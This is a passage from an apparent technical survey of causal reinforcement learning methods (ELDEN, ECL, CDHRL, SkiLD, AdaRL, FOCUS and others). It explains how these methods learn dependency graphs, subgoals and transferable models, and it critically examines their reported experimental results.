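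To get usable derivatives for switches and other discrete variables, ELDEN trains on blends of pairs of recorded examples, so its training data also include values between "on" and "off". Hu and colleagues compared the resulting graphs with those from pointwise conditional mutual information, which applies CDL's comparison of two predictions to each step separately. In a simulated kitchen, ELDEN had a larger area under the ROC curve (0.66 against 0.60) but a slightly lower best F1 score (0.25 against 0.28). The same pattern held in two household tasks on a grid. ELDEN's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation, since the other method makes a separate prediction for each object it leaves out.

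In the main experiment, agents had to complete chains of steps and were rewarded only at the end. In the car-washing task, for example, they had to soak a rag in a sink, clean the car with it and then wash the rag with soap in a bucket. ELDEN learned all four tasks and was the only method to succeed on three of them (car washing, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and the kitchen). The baselines were CAI, two curiosity methods and an agent with no bonus. On the simplest task, thawing a fish, an agent with a curiosity bonus learned faster than ELDEN.

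The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Each method had only three runs, and on the harder tasks one of ELDEN's runs failed to find a good policy. The agents chose among ready-made skills such as moving to an object or picking it up, so they didn't have to learn to control the arm. The setup was also harder for CAI than its original experiments, in which the researchers had specified the block as the target. Here the bonus rewarded influence over as many objects as possible. In the kitchen, an agent that found its graphs with pointwise conditional mutual information also learned the task, which suggests that the type of bonus mattered more than the use of derivatives.

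ELDEN's bonus is misleading when the models agree on a wrong answer. If an interaction is so rare that all five models miss it, they all predict no edge, and the agent gets no bonus for returning. In the kitchen environment, ELDEN failed unless training gave extra weight to transitions that the models predicted badly. It also failed when the derivative threshold was poorly chosen, because the models then found edges everywhere or nowhere. Even with correct graphs, the bonus doesn't help with tasks that require precision, such as turning the meatball to a particular angle. When the task was to reach one spot in an empty room, curiosity learned faster than ELDEN.

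### ECL: exploring with a causal model

CAI and ELDEN use what they learn about influence to collect data for a policy. ECL, the framework in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, also uses the data to improve a global dynamics graph. A better graph is expected to give the agent more control, and more control is expected to reveal more of the graph. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) makes a related connection in psychology and reports initial experiments in which children and adults were sensitive to controllability when choosing how to intervene.

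ECL works in three stages:

1. It collects data with CDL's exploration reward and uses them to learn a dense dynamics model, a graph, and a model that predicts the task reward from the variables that the graph keeps.
2. It alternates between training an exploration policy and updating the graph with the data that this policy collects. The dynamics network itself stays fixed.
3. It plans actions for the task with the learned models, adding a curiosity reward.

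The stated aim of the second stage is to maximise the difference between two empowerments, one calculated with the graph and one with the dense model. The paper rewrites this difference as two entropy terms plus

KL( p̂(s′ | s, a, graph) ‖ p̂(s′ | s, a) )

and the implementation keeps only this last term. It measures how much the two models' predictions differ, which is not the same as control. Suppose the gripper touches the block and the dense model has learned that each push works 90% of the time, but the graph lacks the edge from action to block and so predicts 50:50. Empowerment is 0 bits with the graph and 0.53 bits with the dense model, so the stated aim gives −0.53 and would steer the agent away. The KL term is +0.74 bits and attracts it. If the graph had the edge and both models were right, the KL term would be zero, even though the agent had as much control as possible.

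The implemented version is probably more useful for finding missing edges, because it sends the agent where the graph may be wrong. But it makes ECL's exploration much closer to CDL's, which also rewards a gap between a dense prediction and a prediction from the inferred parents. In an ablation on three control tasks, maximising empowerment under the graph alone worked well, though not as well as maximising the difference between the models.

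### ECL compared with CDL

In the chemical environment, ECL's graphs were noticeably better than CDL's only on the full graph. There, ECL found 97% of the true edges and CDL found 92%, while 96% of the edges ECL drew and 97% of those CDL drew were real. The improvement therefore came from finding more of the true edges, as expected if exploration visited the places where the graph was incomplete.

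ECL also got higher rewards than CDL across seven tasks, which included matching colours, pushing objects, and reaching for, picking up and stacking blocks. Its lead was clearest in the manipulation environment. The version of ECL with a sparsity mask only matched CDL. The paper plots the rewards without giving numbers. ECL took less than 10% more computing time on the two chemical tasks where the researchers measured it.

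It is not clear that the better graph explains the higher rewards. The curiosity reward in the third stage is

KL( environment ‖ graph model ) − KL( environment ‖ dense model )

The environment's probabilities cancel out, leaving the average of log [ dense prediction / graph prediction ]. CDL uses essentially the same quantity to collect data, while ECL applies it as the agent learns the task. With the weight of this reward set to zero in the chemical environment, ECL's rewards were only comparable to CDL's. Most of ECL's advantage there may therefore come from exploring during task learning, not from empowerment or a more accurate graph. Too large a weight made training unstable.

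In its image experiments, ECL takes its variables from IFactor's image encoder and uses IFactor as the main baseline. The experiments leave out CDL, which needs named state variables. The five tasks were the modified CartPole, the RoboDesk television task and three simulated tasks (running, walking and reaching) with videos playing in the background. ECL learned CartPole from less experience than IFactor, had a higher average return on RoboDesk and was more stable on the other three. When the videos were removed from those three, ECL also beat DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. Because ECL and IFactor share an encoder and its default settings, comparing them is a reasonable test of what ECL adds, but the paper again reports the results only as curves.

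ECL learns one global graph, so it can't represent the state-specific influences that CAI and ELDEN detect. The ECL paper lists local graphs and changing dynamics as future work, and notes that ECL increases control in general without separating the different things an agent can do. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves in that direction by using the discovered dependencies as an abstract transition model for a hierarchy of policies, which reduces the need to model the dynamics in detail.

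## CDHRL and SkiLD: deriving subgoals and skills from dependencies

Exploration bonuses can lead an agent to a block, but a long task also requires doing things in the right order. In Minecraft, for example, a player needs a pickaxe to mine iron ore, a stick to make the pickaxe and wood to make the stick. An agent that acts at random and is rewarded only for getting the iron ore may never receive that reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses a subgoal, such as "get a stick", and a lower-level policy, often called a skill, chooses the actions that achieve it. The hard part is finding useful subgoals without a person listing them. Learned dependencies offer a way to find them. If sticks affect pickaxes, an agent that can get sticks should next learn to get a pickaxe.

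### CDHRL: learning the graph and the subgoals in turn

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning*, propose CDHRL, which alternates between learning a dynamics graph and learning to control the variables in it. Each subgoal is to increase or decrease one named variable, such as the number of sticks in the backpack. CDHRL keeps a list of controllable variables, which at first contains only the agent's action, and repeats four steps:

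1. For each controllable variable, pick a value at random, use the trained policies to bring the variable to that value, and record what happens until it changes again.
2. Learn from these recordings which variables affect which others at the next step.
3. Find the variables that are not on the list but whose parents all are, and train policies to increase and decrease them.
4. Add a variable to the list if its policies succeed often enough.

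The loop ends when step 3 finds no new candidates. CDHRL then trains a top-level policy on the task reward, with the learned subgoals as its actions.

In 2D-Minecraft, a simplified version of the game on a 10 × 10 grid, an ideal run up to the first iron ore would look like this:

| Round | Controllable variables at the start | New edges | New subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action | action → wood, action → stone | gain or lose wood, gain or lose stone |
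| 2 | action, wood, stone | wood → stick | gain or lose a stick |
| 3 | action, wood, stone, stick | stick → stone pickaxe, stone → stone pickaxe | gain or lose a stone pickaxe |
| 4 | all of these and stone pickaxe | stone pickaxe → iron ore | gain or lose iron ore |

Each round makes the next edge easier to find. Suppose that random play produces wood in 10% of episodes, a stick in 10% of the episodes that start with wood, and a pickaxe in 10% of the episodes that start with a stick and a stone. Random play that starts from nothing then produces a pickaxe in at most about 1 episode in 1,000. If trained policies first supply the stick and the stone, random play produces a pickaxe in 1 episode in 10, so the agent sees evidence for the edge from stick to pickaxe at least about 100 times as often.

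The graph also limits each policy's choices. The policy for a new subgoal can take a basic action or call a subgoal of one of the parents of the variable it controls. For sticks, this gives eight choices, the six basic actions plus gaining or losing wood. A policy that could call every subgoal for all 21 item variables would have 48 choices.

CDHRL learns a separate probability for each edge, like the sparsity mask compared with CDL. It trains a prediction network for each variable on randomly drawn graphs. It then holds the networks fixed, draws 25 graphs and gives more weight to those with which the networks predict the recordings better. Each edge's probability moves towards that edge's weighted share of the graphs. For example, an edge's probability rises from 0.5 if the graphs containing it have 90% of the weight. CDHRL keeps the edges whose probabilities end above 0.8.

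Peng and colleagues call the recordings intervention data because the agent changes the number of sticks on purpose. But this isolates the effect of sticks less well than setting the number from outside would. A policy that makes a stick also takes the agent to where it can craft, so anything else that happens there will correlate with having a stick.

### Results in two survival and crafting games

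The experiments used 2D-Minecraft, where the only reward is for getting a diamond, and Eden, a survival game where the only reward is a penalty for dying. The baselines included HAC and LESSON, which discover subgoals through random exploration, and MEGA, which first practises subgoals in an order based on its training progress. An "oracle" agent received a list of subgoals after the researchers had removed the unreachable and useless ones.

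CDHRL learned fastest and performed best in both games, averaged over eight trials, even counting the steps it spent on the loop. During the first million steps in 2D-Minecraft, HAC, LESSON and the oracle almost never found a diamond. The oracle's failure suggests that a list of useful subgoals isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which depend on which. However, the oracle had only two levels of policy and no practice stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the dependencies.

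In a second, more direct test of the loop, Peng and colleagues learned the 2D-Minecraft graph once from data collected by the trained policies and once from data collected with random actions. The graph from the trained policies' data was closer to the true one, especially on a measure of whether a graph implies the right effects of interventions. This supports the claim that better control leads to a better graph.

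CDHRL practises every subgoal it can reach, whether or not the task needs it. The variables in 2D-Minecraft include earrings, bracelets and necklaces, which don't help the agent get a diamond. The amount of unnecessary training could grow quickly in larger worlds. If each controllable item makes three new ones reachable and the goal is four levels up, the agent trains on 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 items, though only four are on the path to the goal. An agent could avoid much of this training by first practising the variables most likely to lead to the goal. It would have to estimate which ones these are from an incomplete graph, though, and a wrong guess could leave the necessary branch unexplored. CDHRL's broader search also lets the agent reuse the subgoals for a different goal.

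### Effects that arrive late

CDHRL compares each state only with the next one, so it can miss an effect that takes longer. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in versions of 2D-Minecraft and MiniGrid, another grid world, where the result of an action or a crafting step appears after a random number of steps. The method learns a separate graph for each possible delay up to a maximum and estimates how likely each delay is for each variable, such as a 70% chance that wood arrives after two steps and a 30% chance that it arrives after three. The policies also receive an empowerment bonus, which favours subgoals with strong and predictable effects over these delays.

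CDHRL improved substantially when Zhao and colleagues modified it to look for effects at exactly the maximum delay. With a maximum of four steps and little randomness, the modified version did slightly better than DECHRL at producing iron. The modified version got worse with a maximum of eight steps, because a single fixed delay fitted most effects badly. DECHRL's advantage grew as delays became longer and more variable.

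DECHRL's estimates of the delays were good but not exact. The KL divergence between the estimated and true distributions was below 0.5 in 14 of the 20 cases tested, but it reached 2.06 for silver ore, the last item in its chain, when delays varied most. Without the empowerment bonus, success at making the stone axe fell from 99% to 83%, and at getting silver ore from 99% to 93%.

Learning a graph for every delay multiplies the computation in that stage by the maximum delay. With a maximum of 24 steps, considering only every fourth delay requires 6 graphs instead of 24, and the agent still performed well. From an analysis of the algorithms, Zhao and colleagues conclude that DECHRL needs more computation than CDHRL and about as much as D3HRL, which learns one fixed delay per effect and runs extra tests for spurious correlations. They didn't measure running times for this comparison.

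### Granger-causal chains of skills

CDHRL and DECHRL both need variables with a few distinct values, such as whether the backpack contains a stick. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (Chuck, Black and colleagues, 2023) builds a hierarchy for positions and velocities. Its method, COInS, detects when one object affects another by comparing two predictions, in the spirit of Granger's test. A passive model predicts an object from its own current state, and an active model also uses the state of a second object. COInS infers an interaction at a given step only if the active model predicts well and the passive model predicts badly. If both predict badly, the object's change is probably due to chance or a third object.

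In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit blocks, the ball hits the paddle only about once in 1,000 steps under random play. Averaging over all steps would almost hide such a rare effect, so COInS averages the gain from the active model only over the steps where it detects an interaction.

The agent starts with its basic actions and looks for the object they affect most clearly, which is the paddle. It trains a skill that moves the paddle to a chosen position, then looks for an object that the paddle affects and finds the ball. COInS also checks which features of the ball change at the moment of a bounce. The velocity changes but the position does not, so the next skill learns to send the ball off at a chosen velocity. Each skill uses the goals of the previous one as its actions, so the ball skill chooses where to put the paddle instead of choosing every movement.

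After 300,000 steps, COInS matched or beat the Breakout scores of the other methods, most of which trained for 5 million steps. An older method that also looks for interactions learned even faster but could not control the angle of the ball's bounce. That control mattered in six variants of the game with different layouts and rewards. The table gives average scores for an agent trained from scratch, an agent trained on the original game and then retrained on the variant, and COInS.

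| Variant | From scratch | Retrained | COInS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block to hit, penalty for each bounce | −5.8 | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| The same with unbreakable obstacles | −7.1 | −6.1 | −4.2 |
| One large block to hit in a single bounce | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Half the blocks carry a penalty | 2.9 | −7.0 | 3.6 |
| Unbreakable blocks in the centre, penalty for each bounce | −37 | −42 | −12 |
| Reward for getting close to a chosen block | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

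The other two agents had 5 million steps on each variant, while COInS needed as few as 500,000. Its lead on the large block is within the variation between runs. The variants also mostly reward aiming, which the ball skill provides, so they are a favourable test of transfer.

### SkiLD: a skill for each local graph

COInS can't represent that a pickaxe needs both a stick and a stone, because it builds a single chain and considers objects in pairs. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a skill by a whole local graph that the agent should bring about. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a robot can cut a peach with a knife. One skill might be to make the hand affect the knife, and another to make the hand affect the knife and the knife affect the peach in the same step.

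SkiLD has two policies during training. Every L steps, the upper one chooses a target graph g, and SkiLD draws a number b at random from 1 to K. The lower one then chooses basic actions and receives the reward

[1 if the graph of this step equals g, otherwise 0] × (1 + λ · log q(b | s, g))

Here q is a network that predicts b from the current state, and λ weights this term. The term encourages the agent to learn several ways of producing the same graph, such as hammering a nail into different places. For example, with K = 4 and λ = 0.1, the reward for producing the right graph is 1 if the state makes b obvious (q = 1) and about 0.86 if the network can only guess (q = 1/4). Producing the wrong graph always gives 0.

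SkiLD finds the dependency graph at each step with the pointwise version of CDL's test, which Hu and colleagues had compared with ELDEN's derivatives. It also uses hindsight experience replay, with graphs as goals.

The upper policy can't try every possible graph. A car-washing task with six objects has 6 × 7 = 42 possible edges, counting those from the action, and so about 4.4 trillion graphs, most of them impossible to produce. SkiLD chooses targets only from graphs that have already occurred, and rewards the upper policy with 1/√C, where C is the number of times the resulting graph has occurred. The reward is 1 for a graph seen once and 0.01 for one seen 10,000 times, so training moves towards rare interactions. As the agent masters one interaction, such as grasping the knife, it becomes more likely to discover the next by chance.

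For a new task, SkiLD keeps the lower policy fixed and trains a policy that selects a graph and a value of b every L steps.

### Comparison with diversity-based skills

The usual way to learn skills without a task reward is to make them different from each other. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) introduced DIAYN, which rewards an agent when an observer can tell which skill it is using from the states it visits. With 16 equally likely skills, the states can reveal at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits about which skill is in use. A robot can reach this maximum by moving its hand to 16 different places, so the objective gives it no incentive to pick up a knife.

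*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) compared skill-discovery methods in a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. DIAYN's skills achieved 4 of them on average, and two other methods achieved 2 and 0, because they mostly varied the robot's own position. The paper's method, CSD, favours changes that are hard to control. It learned to handle objects without a dependency graph, and its skills achieved 10 of the tasks.

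Wang and colleagues compared SkiLD with DIAYN and CSD in the car-washing task, which is much like ELDEN's. Each method trained for 10 million steps without a reward, then ran 500 episodes with randomly chosen skills. DIAYN and CSD learned only to handle one object at a time, for example by picking up the rag or the soap. SkiLD also soaked the rag and cleaned the car with it. This measure favours SkiLD, which trains its skills to produce varied graphs. Performance on later tasks is a fairer test. SkiLD did better than the alternatives on most of ten tasks in grid-world households and the simulated kitchen. The alternatives included DIAYN, CSD, COInS, ELDEN and an agent trained directly on the task reward.

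### When an edge is missing or false

If the learned graph is missing an edge, the agent may never start on the task. Chuck and colleagues tested CDL on a task in which a robot arm pushes a block around penalty areas. With random actions, the gripper touched the block about once in 1,500 steps. CDL's model missed the gripper's effect on the block, and its agent never touched the block. The agent scored −30, the same as doing nothing, while COInS scored −21.6.

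In CDHRL, missing an early edge would hide everything that depends on it. If the loop misses the edge from action to wood, wood never becomes controllable, and the agent doesn't collect the data that would reveal how wood affects sticks. The loop may then stop because it has no new candidates. Omissions in the middle of a chain can do less damage. Peng and colleagues found that CDHRL sometimes linked sticks directly to iron ore and skipped the pickaxe. They suggest that such shortcuts may speed up training, although the policy for iron ore then also has to learn to make the pickaxe. When they removed about 10% of the useful variables, performance did not drop significantly.

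DECHRL still reached nearly 100% success at getting silver ore under badly chosen penalty settings, but some runs achieved almost nothing for the first 25,000 episodes. The settings had slowed the learning of the graph and the delays, and the agent could not start training its policies until it had learned both.

False edges, by contrast, create subgoals that the agent may not be able to achieve. CDHRL guards against this in step 4 by rejecting a variable if its policies fail too often. Zhao and colleagues found that a low success-rate threshold admits unreliable subgoals, on which later ones then depend, while a high one can delay learning of everything further along the chain. They settled on 0.5.

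The check also doesn't show whether the agent caused the change. Eden's variables include the time of day, which advances by itself. If CDHRL wrongly drew an edge from the action to the time, a policy for "increase the time" could succeed by waiting. CDHRL would then add the time to its controllable variables and treat the time's natural changes as interventions.

COInS has a related problem with false interactions. Chuck and colleagues report that a larger active model can memorise steps that are hard to predict, including those in which a third object acts on the target. Those steps then look like interactions because the active model predicts them well and the passive model does not. To reduce such errors, they give rare interactions more weight in training and sometimes use the distance between objects to identify steps where an interaction is unlikely.

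SkiLD's reward requires the whole graph to match, so it is sensitive to errors in any edge. A detector that was right about each of the 42 possible edges 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole graph right in only about 66% of steps. Errors that always occur in the same situation would do little harm, because the agent could still learn to produce the mislabelled graph. Random errors would do more harm, because they create graphs that have rarely occurred before, and the novelty reward would then direct the agent towards situations where the detector is unreliable.

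## AdaRL: modelling what changes between environments

Subgoals and skills help an agent with new tasks in an environment whose physics stays the same. If the physics changes, even a model with the correct dynamics graph has to adapt. A factorized model needs few changes if the new environment differs from the old ones in only a few mechanisms, and the assumption that environments differ this way is called sparse mechanism shift. *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses this assumption for transfer. It describes each environment by a short list of numbers, the change vector, and shares the rest of the model across environments.

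### One model for many environments

AdaRL models environment k with three equations:

s′ᵢ = fᵢ(mask ⊙ s, mask · a, mask ⊙ θₖˢ, noise), for each state variable i

o = g(mask ⊙ s, mask · θₖᵒ, noise)

r = h(mask ⊙ s, mask · a, mask · θₖʳ, noise)

The variable o is what the agent observes, such as a camera image, and r is the reward. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and each mask is a separate vector of zeros and ones. The functions and masks are the same in every environment. Only the change vector θₖ differs between environments. It is constant within each environment and has separate parts for the dynamics, the observations and the reward.

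The shared masks must include an edge if it exists in any environment. If a fan blows on the pole in only one room, the masks include the fan's influence for every room, and the change vector switches it off in the others.

AdaRL's policy uses only the state variables and change factors with a path to a present or future reward, much as CBM keeps the reward's ancestors. This always excludes the observation part θₖᵒ. A new background colour, for example, can change how the agent should read an image, but not which action is best once the agent knows the state.

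Huang and colleagues prove that if the agent observes the state and faithfulness holds, the data determine the masks. Their proof treats the environment's number k as an extra variable. If k still helps to predict a state variable after accounting for that variable's parents, the variable's mechanism differs between environments. The data can therefore show which mechanisms changed without anyone measuring θ.

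### From source environments to a new one

AdaRL first collects data by taking random actions in several source environments. A neural network then learns the three equations from these data, together with one change vector per environment, by reconstructing the current observation and reward and predicting the next ones. Penalties on the number of edges and on the differences between environments' change vectors keep the changes small and local.

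AdaRL then trains a single policy on all the source environments, with the change vector θ as an extra input. In the new environment, the agent collects a few samples, keeps every network weight fixed and adjusts only θ until the model fits the samples. It then puts this θ into the policy and acts, with no further policy training.

The main example is Cartpole, the pole-balancing task. The source environments had gravity 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the new ones had 15 (inside the training range) or 55 (outside it). The agent never received these numbers, but the change factor it learned was roughly a linear function of gravity.

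A simplified version of the task shows why a few samples can be enough. Suppose the pole's angular velocity ω follows

ω′ = ω + 0.02 · (g · φ + b · a) + noise

where g is gravity, φ is the pole's angle, a is +1 or −1 for a push to the right or left, and b is the effect of a push. If the agent knows b from the source environments, each transition gives an estimate of g. With φ = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the standard error of one estimate is 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5, too large to distinguish gravity 15 from gravity 20. It falls to about 1.1 with 20 transitions and 0.7 with 50. Retraining a whole network would mean estimating thousands of weights from the same transitions.

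### Scores inside and outside the training range

The table shows average Cartpole scores over 30 runs when the agent observed the true state. The cart's mass ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 in the source environments. The pooled baseline, which learned one fixed model from all the source data, and the version without masks also had 50 samples. The last column shows scores for an agent trained entirely in the new environment.

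| New environment | Pooled | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL, 20 samples | AdaRL, 50 samples | AdaRL, 10,000 samples | Trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity 15 | 1,099 | 1,941 | 1,943 | 2,218 | 2,365 | 2,486 |
| Gravity 55 | 205 | 440 | 396 | 508 | 605 | 694 |
| Mass 1.0 | 749 | 1,946 | 1,962 | 2,260 | 2,415 | 2,678 |
| Mass 5.5 | 371 | 875 | 1,114 | 1,002 | 1,264 | 1,406 |
| Both, inside the range | 365 | 1,157 | 1,393 | 1,428 | 1,589 | 1,984 |
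| Both, outside the range | 337 | 596 | 531 | 689 | 769 | 939 |

With 50 samples, AdaRL reached 89% of the score in the last column at gravity 15 and 73% at gravity 55. It beat two meta-learning methods, CAVIA and PEARL, which train on many tasks to adapt quickly to a new one. But the scores varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation at gravity 15 was 982), and some of these leads were not statistically significant. At mass 5.5 with 10,000 samples, PEARL did slightly better than AdaRL.

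The version without masks used the same change vector but connected all the variables to each other. Adding the masks raised scores by 14% to 23%, so most of the gain over the pooled baseline came from the change vector rather than the graph.

The AdaRL paper also bounds the error of the learned value function, but the bound does little to explain these results. The error lies between 0 and 1, and one term of the bound depends on the number of source environments n. At 95% confidence, that term is at least √(ln(40n) / (2(n − 1))), which is 0.81 for five environments and falls to 0.1 at about 500. Five gravities were enough in practice, probably because a single smoothly varying number described the differences between them.

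### The alternative: discard whatever varies

An agent can also look for the part of the state that behaves the same way in every environment and ignore the rest. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, did this for families of environments with the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards but different observations.

Their method relies on the idea that a causal relationship stays the same when something else changes. In the earlier example, a lever sets a door's angle and a gauge tracks the lever. Suppose the gauge shows the lever's true position in one environment and twice that position in another. The door's angle equals the lever's position in both environments, but it equals the gauge's reading in the first and half the reading in the second. Only the lever predicts the angle in the same way in both, so the method drops the gauge. No amount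 of data from the first environment alone could have justified this choice, because the lever and gauge always match there.

The linear version finds the variables that predict the reward invariantly, then the invariant predictors of those variables, and so on until it finds no new variables. This gives the reward's ancestors, as in CBM. The search time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 variables already have about a million subsets.

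A neural version handles images and nonlinear dynamics. It learns a shared encoding and a separate one for each environment. It also trains a classifier to predict the environment from the shared encoding, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a Cartpole task with a misleading extra input, a scaled copy of the state. The copy was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test time. They added slight noise to the true state, so the copy was more precise during training. Their method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than an ordinary agent trained on data from both environments. In a test with new camera angles, the method's error in imitating an expert still grew during training, though more slowly than the baselines' errors.

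### When to discard and when to model

Discarding what changes is better when the change doesn't affect the best action, as with a background colour or a misleading copy. This needs no data from the new environment, whereas AdaRL has to estimate θ before it can act.

A change in gravity is different, because the best push depends on it. Zhang and colleagues rule out such changes by assuming that all environments share the same dynamics. Without that assumption, their test would find no set of state variables that predicts the pole's next velocity in the same way in every environment. A pole also falls faster under strong gravity, so the classifier could use its velocity to help identify the environment, and training would push the encoder to hide information that the agent needs. Huang and colleagues add that the invariant part may shrink as the number of environments grows, so collecting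 more varied data could leave the agent with less to use.

Neither paper includes a direct comparison of the methods. The nearest evidence is AdaRL's comparison with PSM, a method that groups states that require the same behaviour. AdaRL and PSM both learned from images and had 50 samples from the new environment.

| New environment | PSM | AdaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, yellow background | 19.0 | 19.1 |
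| Pong, image shrunk by a factor of 9 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| Cartpole, mass 1.0 | 1,892 | 1,913 |
| Cartpole, gravity 55 | 274 | 353 |

The results for colour and gravity fit the argument, but those for mass and image size don't. PSM nearly matched AdaRL when the mass changed and did much worse when only the image size changed. How well each network learned to extract information from the images probably mattered as much as whether the method kept or discarded the variation.

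### Changes during an episode

AdaRL's change vector is constant, so it can't represent a wind that rises and falls while a robot runs. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces FANS-RL, which lets the vector change over time. It adds an equation, with its own mask, that predicts each change factor from the previous values of the change factors. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past inputs, learns to infer the factors from the history of states, actions and rewards. When changes are smooth, the last estimate from one episode is the starting point for the next.

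FANS-RL handles sudden changes more simply, by assuming that they happen at specified steps and updating the vector only then. This version does not cover a gust that arrives at an unspecified step.

Feng and colleagues tested FANS-RL on simulated robots with changing wind, gravity, body mass or target speed. It did better than four methods that mostly put all changes into one shared vector, and its lead grew as the changes became faster. When a robot arm had to insert a peg into a target that moved between episodes, FANS-RL's best average return was 18.0, compared with 12.5 for the best competitor, a figure taken from that method's own paper. Only the reward changed in this test, so it does not show how well FANS-RL tracks changing physics. When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, losing the factored representation reduced performance the most.

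FANS-RL's theory is weaker than AdaRL's in one respect. If the change factors are hidden, the data determine which state variables they affect but not how the factors influence each other. The guarantees don't hold for camera images. FANS-RL also learns its masks once, from the first recordings, and keeps them fixed while it trains the policy. The change vector can switch an edge off but can't add one, so the model can't include an influence that was absent from those recordings.

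### Transfer since 2025

SPARTAN's extra token, which adapts the model to new physics from five recorded sequences, plays the same role as a change vector, but in a model whose graph varies with the situation. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that share their dynamics but differ in their rewards, with random delays between an action and its effect. Its method is called CausalDreamer, the same name as the image-based model described earlier.

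The model predicts the next state from a weighted average of the last K actions. If the last three pushes were +1, −1 and +1, with weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.1 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.4. The average is pulled towards −1, the push that probably took effect. But if the weight is split equally between +1 and −1, the average is 0, and the model predicts the result of not pushing, even though a push did occur.

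The nodes of the "implicit causal graph" are groups of observations, such as positions and velocities. The model learns how strongly each node should influence the others when it corrects its estimate of the current state. The graph does not describe the dynamics, because the model predicts the next state from a single summary that combines all the nodes. Every predicted variable can therefore depend on every earlier one, as in a dense model.

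Zhao and colleagues report that CausalDreamer generally outperformed DreamerV3 and two other baselines on simulated control tasks, and lost much less performance than they did when actions had random delays. Agents that started with knowledge from another task generally learned better than agents that started from scratch, whether the new task was harder or easier. This is evidence that a dynamics model can be reused when the goal changes. The physics stayed the same, so the results don't show whether the model can adapt to new physics. Unlike AdaRL, the agent also had to keep training its policy.

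### When many mechanisms change at once

A change vector saves data only if it is short. With several unknown factors, the agent may also be unable to tell them apart. In the simplified pole equation, suppose the agent always pushes right when the pole leans right, so that a = 1 whenever φ = 0.1. At that angle, the agent can learn only the sum 0.1g + b. Gravity 15 with b = −5 gives −3.5, and so does gravity 25 with b = −6. Both pairs fit every step recorded at that angle, but for the same push they give different predictions at any other angle. Random pushes would let the agent distinguish the two pairs, but it would need more samples and the pole might fall a few times.

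The policy also needs training on combinations of factor values. Covering five values of one factor requires five source environments, but covering every combination of five values for each of five factors requires 3,125. The masks let the dynamics model learn each mechanism separately, but the MoCoDA experiments suggested that this ability does not automatically carry over to the policy.

In AdaRL's experiments, when gravity and mass both changed within the training range, the agent reached 72% of the score of one trained directly in the new environment, compared with 84% to 89% when only one of them changed. With 10,000 samples from the new environment, the figures were 80% and 90% to 95%. More data didn't close the gap, which suggests that both the policy and the estimate of θ contributed to it. FANS-RL still outperformed the other methods with up to three simultaneous changes (wind, gravity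 and target speed), but Feng and colleagues warn that learning the graph already takes a lot of computation at that scale. CausalWorld's hardest protocols change many more variables.

An unfamiliar kind of change can make the agent fail without detecting the problem. If only gravity varied in the source environments, no value of θ represents a slippery track. Fitting θ to data from such a track will still give the gravity value that best reproduces the slipping, and the policy will act on it.

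## FOCUS and BECAUSE: causal world models learned from fixed datasets

AdaRL still needed a few samples from each new environment before it could act there. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. This is attractive in medicine or driving, where trial and error could injure people. CoDA enlarged such datasets by recombining their transitions. FOCUS and BECAUSE instead leave the data unchanged and learn a dynamics model with fewer inputs.

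### How the recorded policy creates false links

The behaviour policy is the person or program that chose the actions in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose speed depends on its pedals but not on its windscreen wipers. A dense model trained on rainy days predicts that the car slows down when the wipers come on. An agent that could drive the car would discover the mistake by trying the wipers on a dry day, but an offline agent can't, and it may learn to turn on the wipers to slow down.

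If the dataset records the rain, the problem is a lack of variety, and a few dry rows with the wipers on would solve it. More data of the same kind don't help if the rain is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose it rains half the time, and the driver uses the wipers in 90% of rainy minutes and 10% of dry ones. The car slows down in 80% of rainy minutes and 20% of dry ones, whatever the wipers do. In the data, it then slows down in 74% of the minutes with the wipers on (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% of the minutes with them off. If somebody switched the wipers on or off at random, the car would slow down in 50% of the minutes either way.

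Prediction error on the recorded data doesn't reveal either problem. A model can predict sunrise perfectly from a rooster's crow, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but an agent using that model might make the rooster crow to bring out the sun.

### FOCUS: independence tests in time order

FOCUS tests every pair of a current variable and a next-step variable for conditional independence. CDL does this by comparing two learned predictions, but FOCUS uses a kernel-based test, which compares how similar the rows are in each variable. The test does not assume linear relationships or a particular data distribution. It returns a p-value, the probability of seeing a dependence at least this strong if the variables were conditionally independent.

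Each test holds fixed the other current variables but no other next-step variable, because fixing a next-step variable can create a false link. Suppose a warning light comes on if the battery was low a moment ago or a door is open now. When the light is on and the door is closed, the battery must have been low, so holding the light fixed makes the battery appear to affect the door. Zhu and colleagues derived the rule about what to hold fixed by going through the possible arrangements of three variables, while CDL proves that a similar test is enough under its assumptions.

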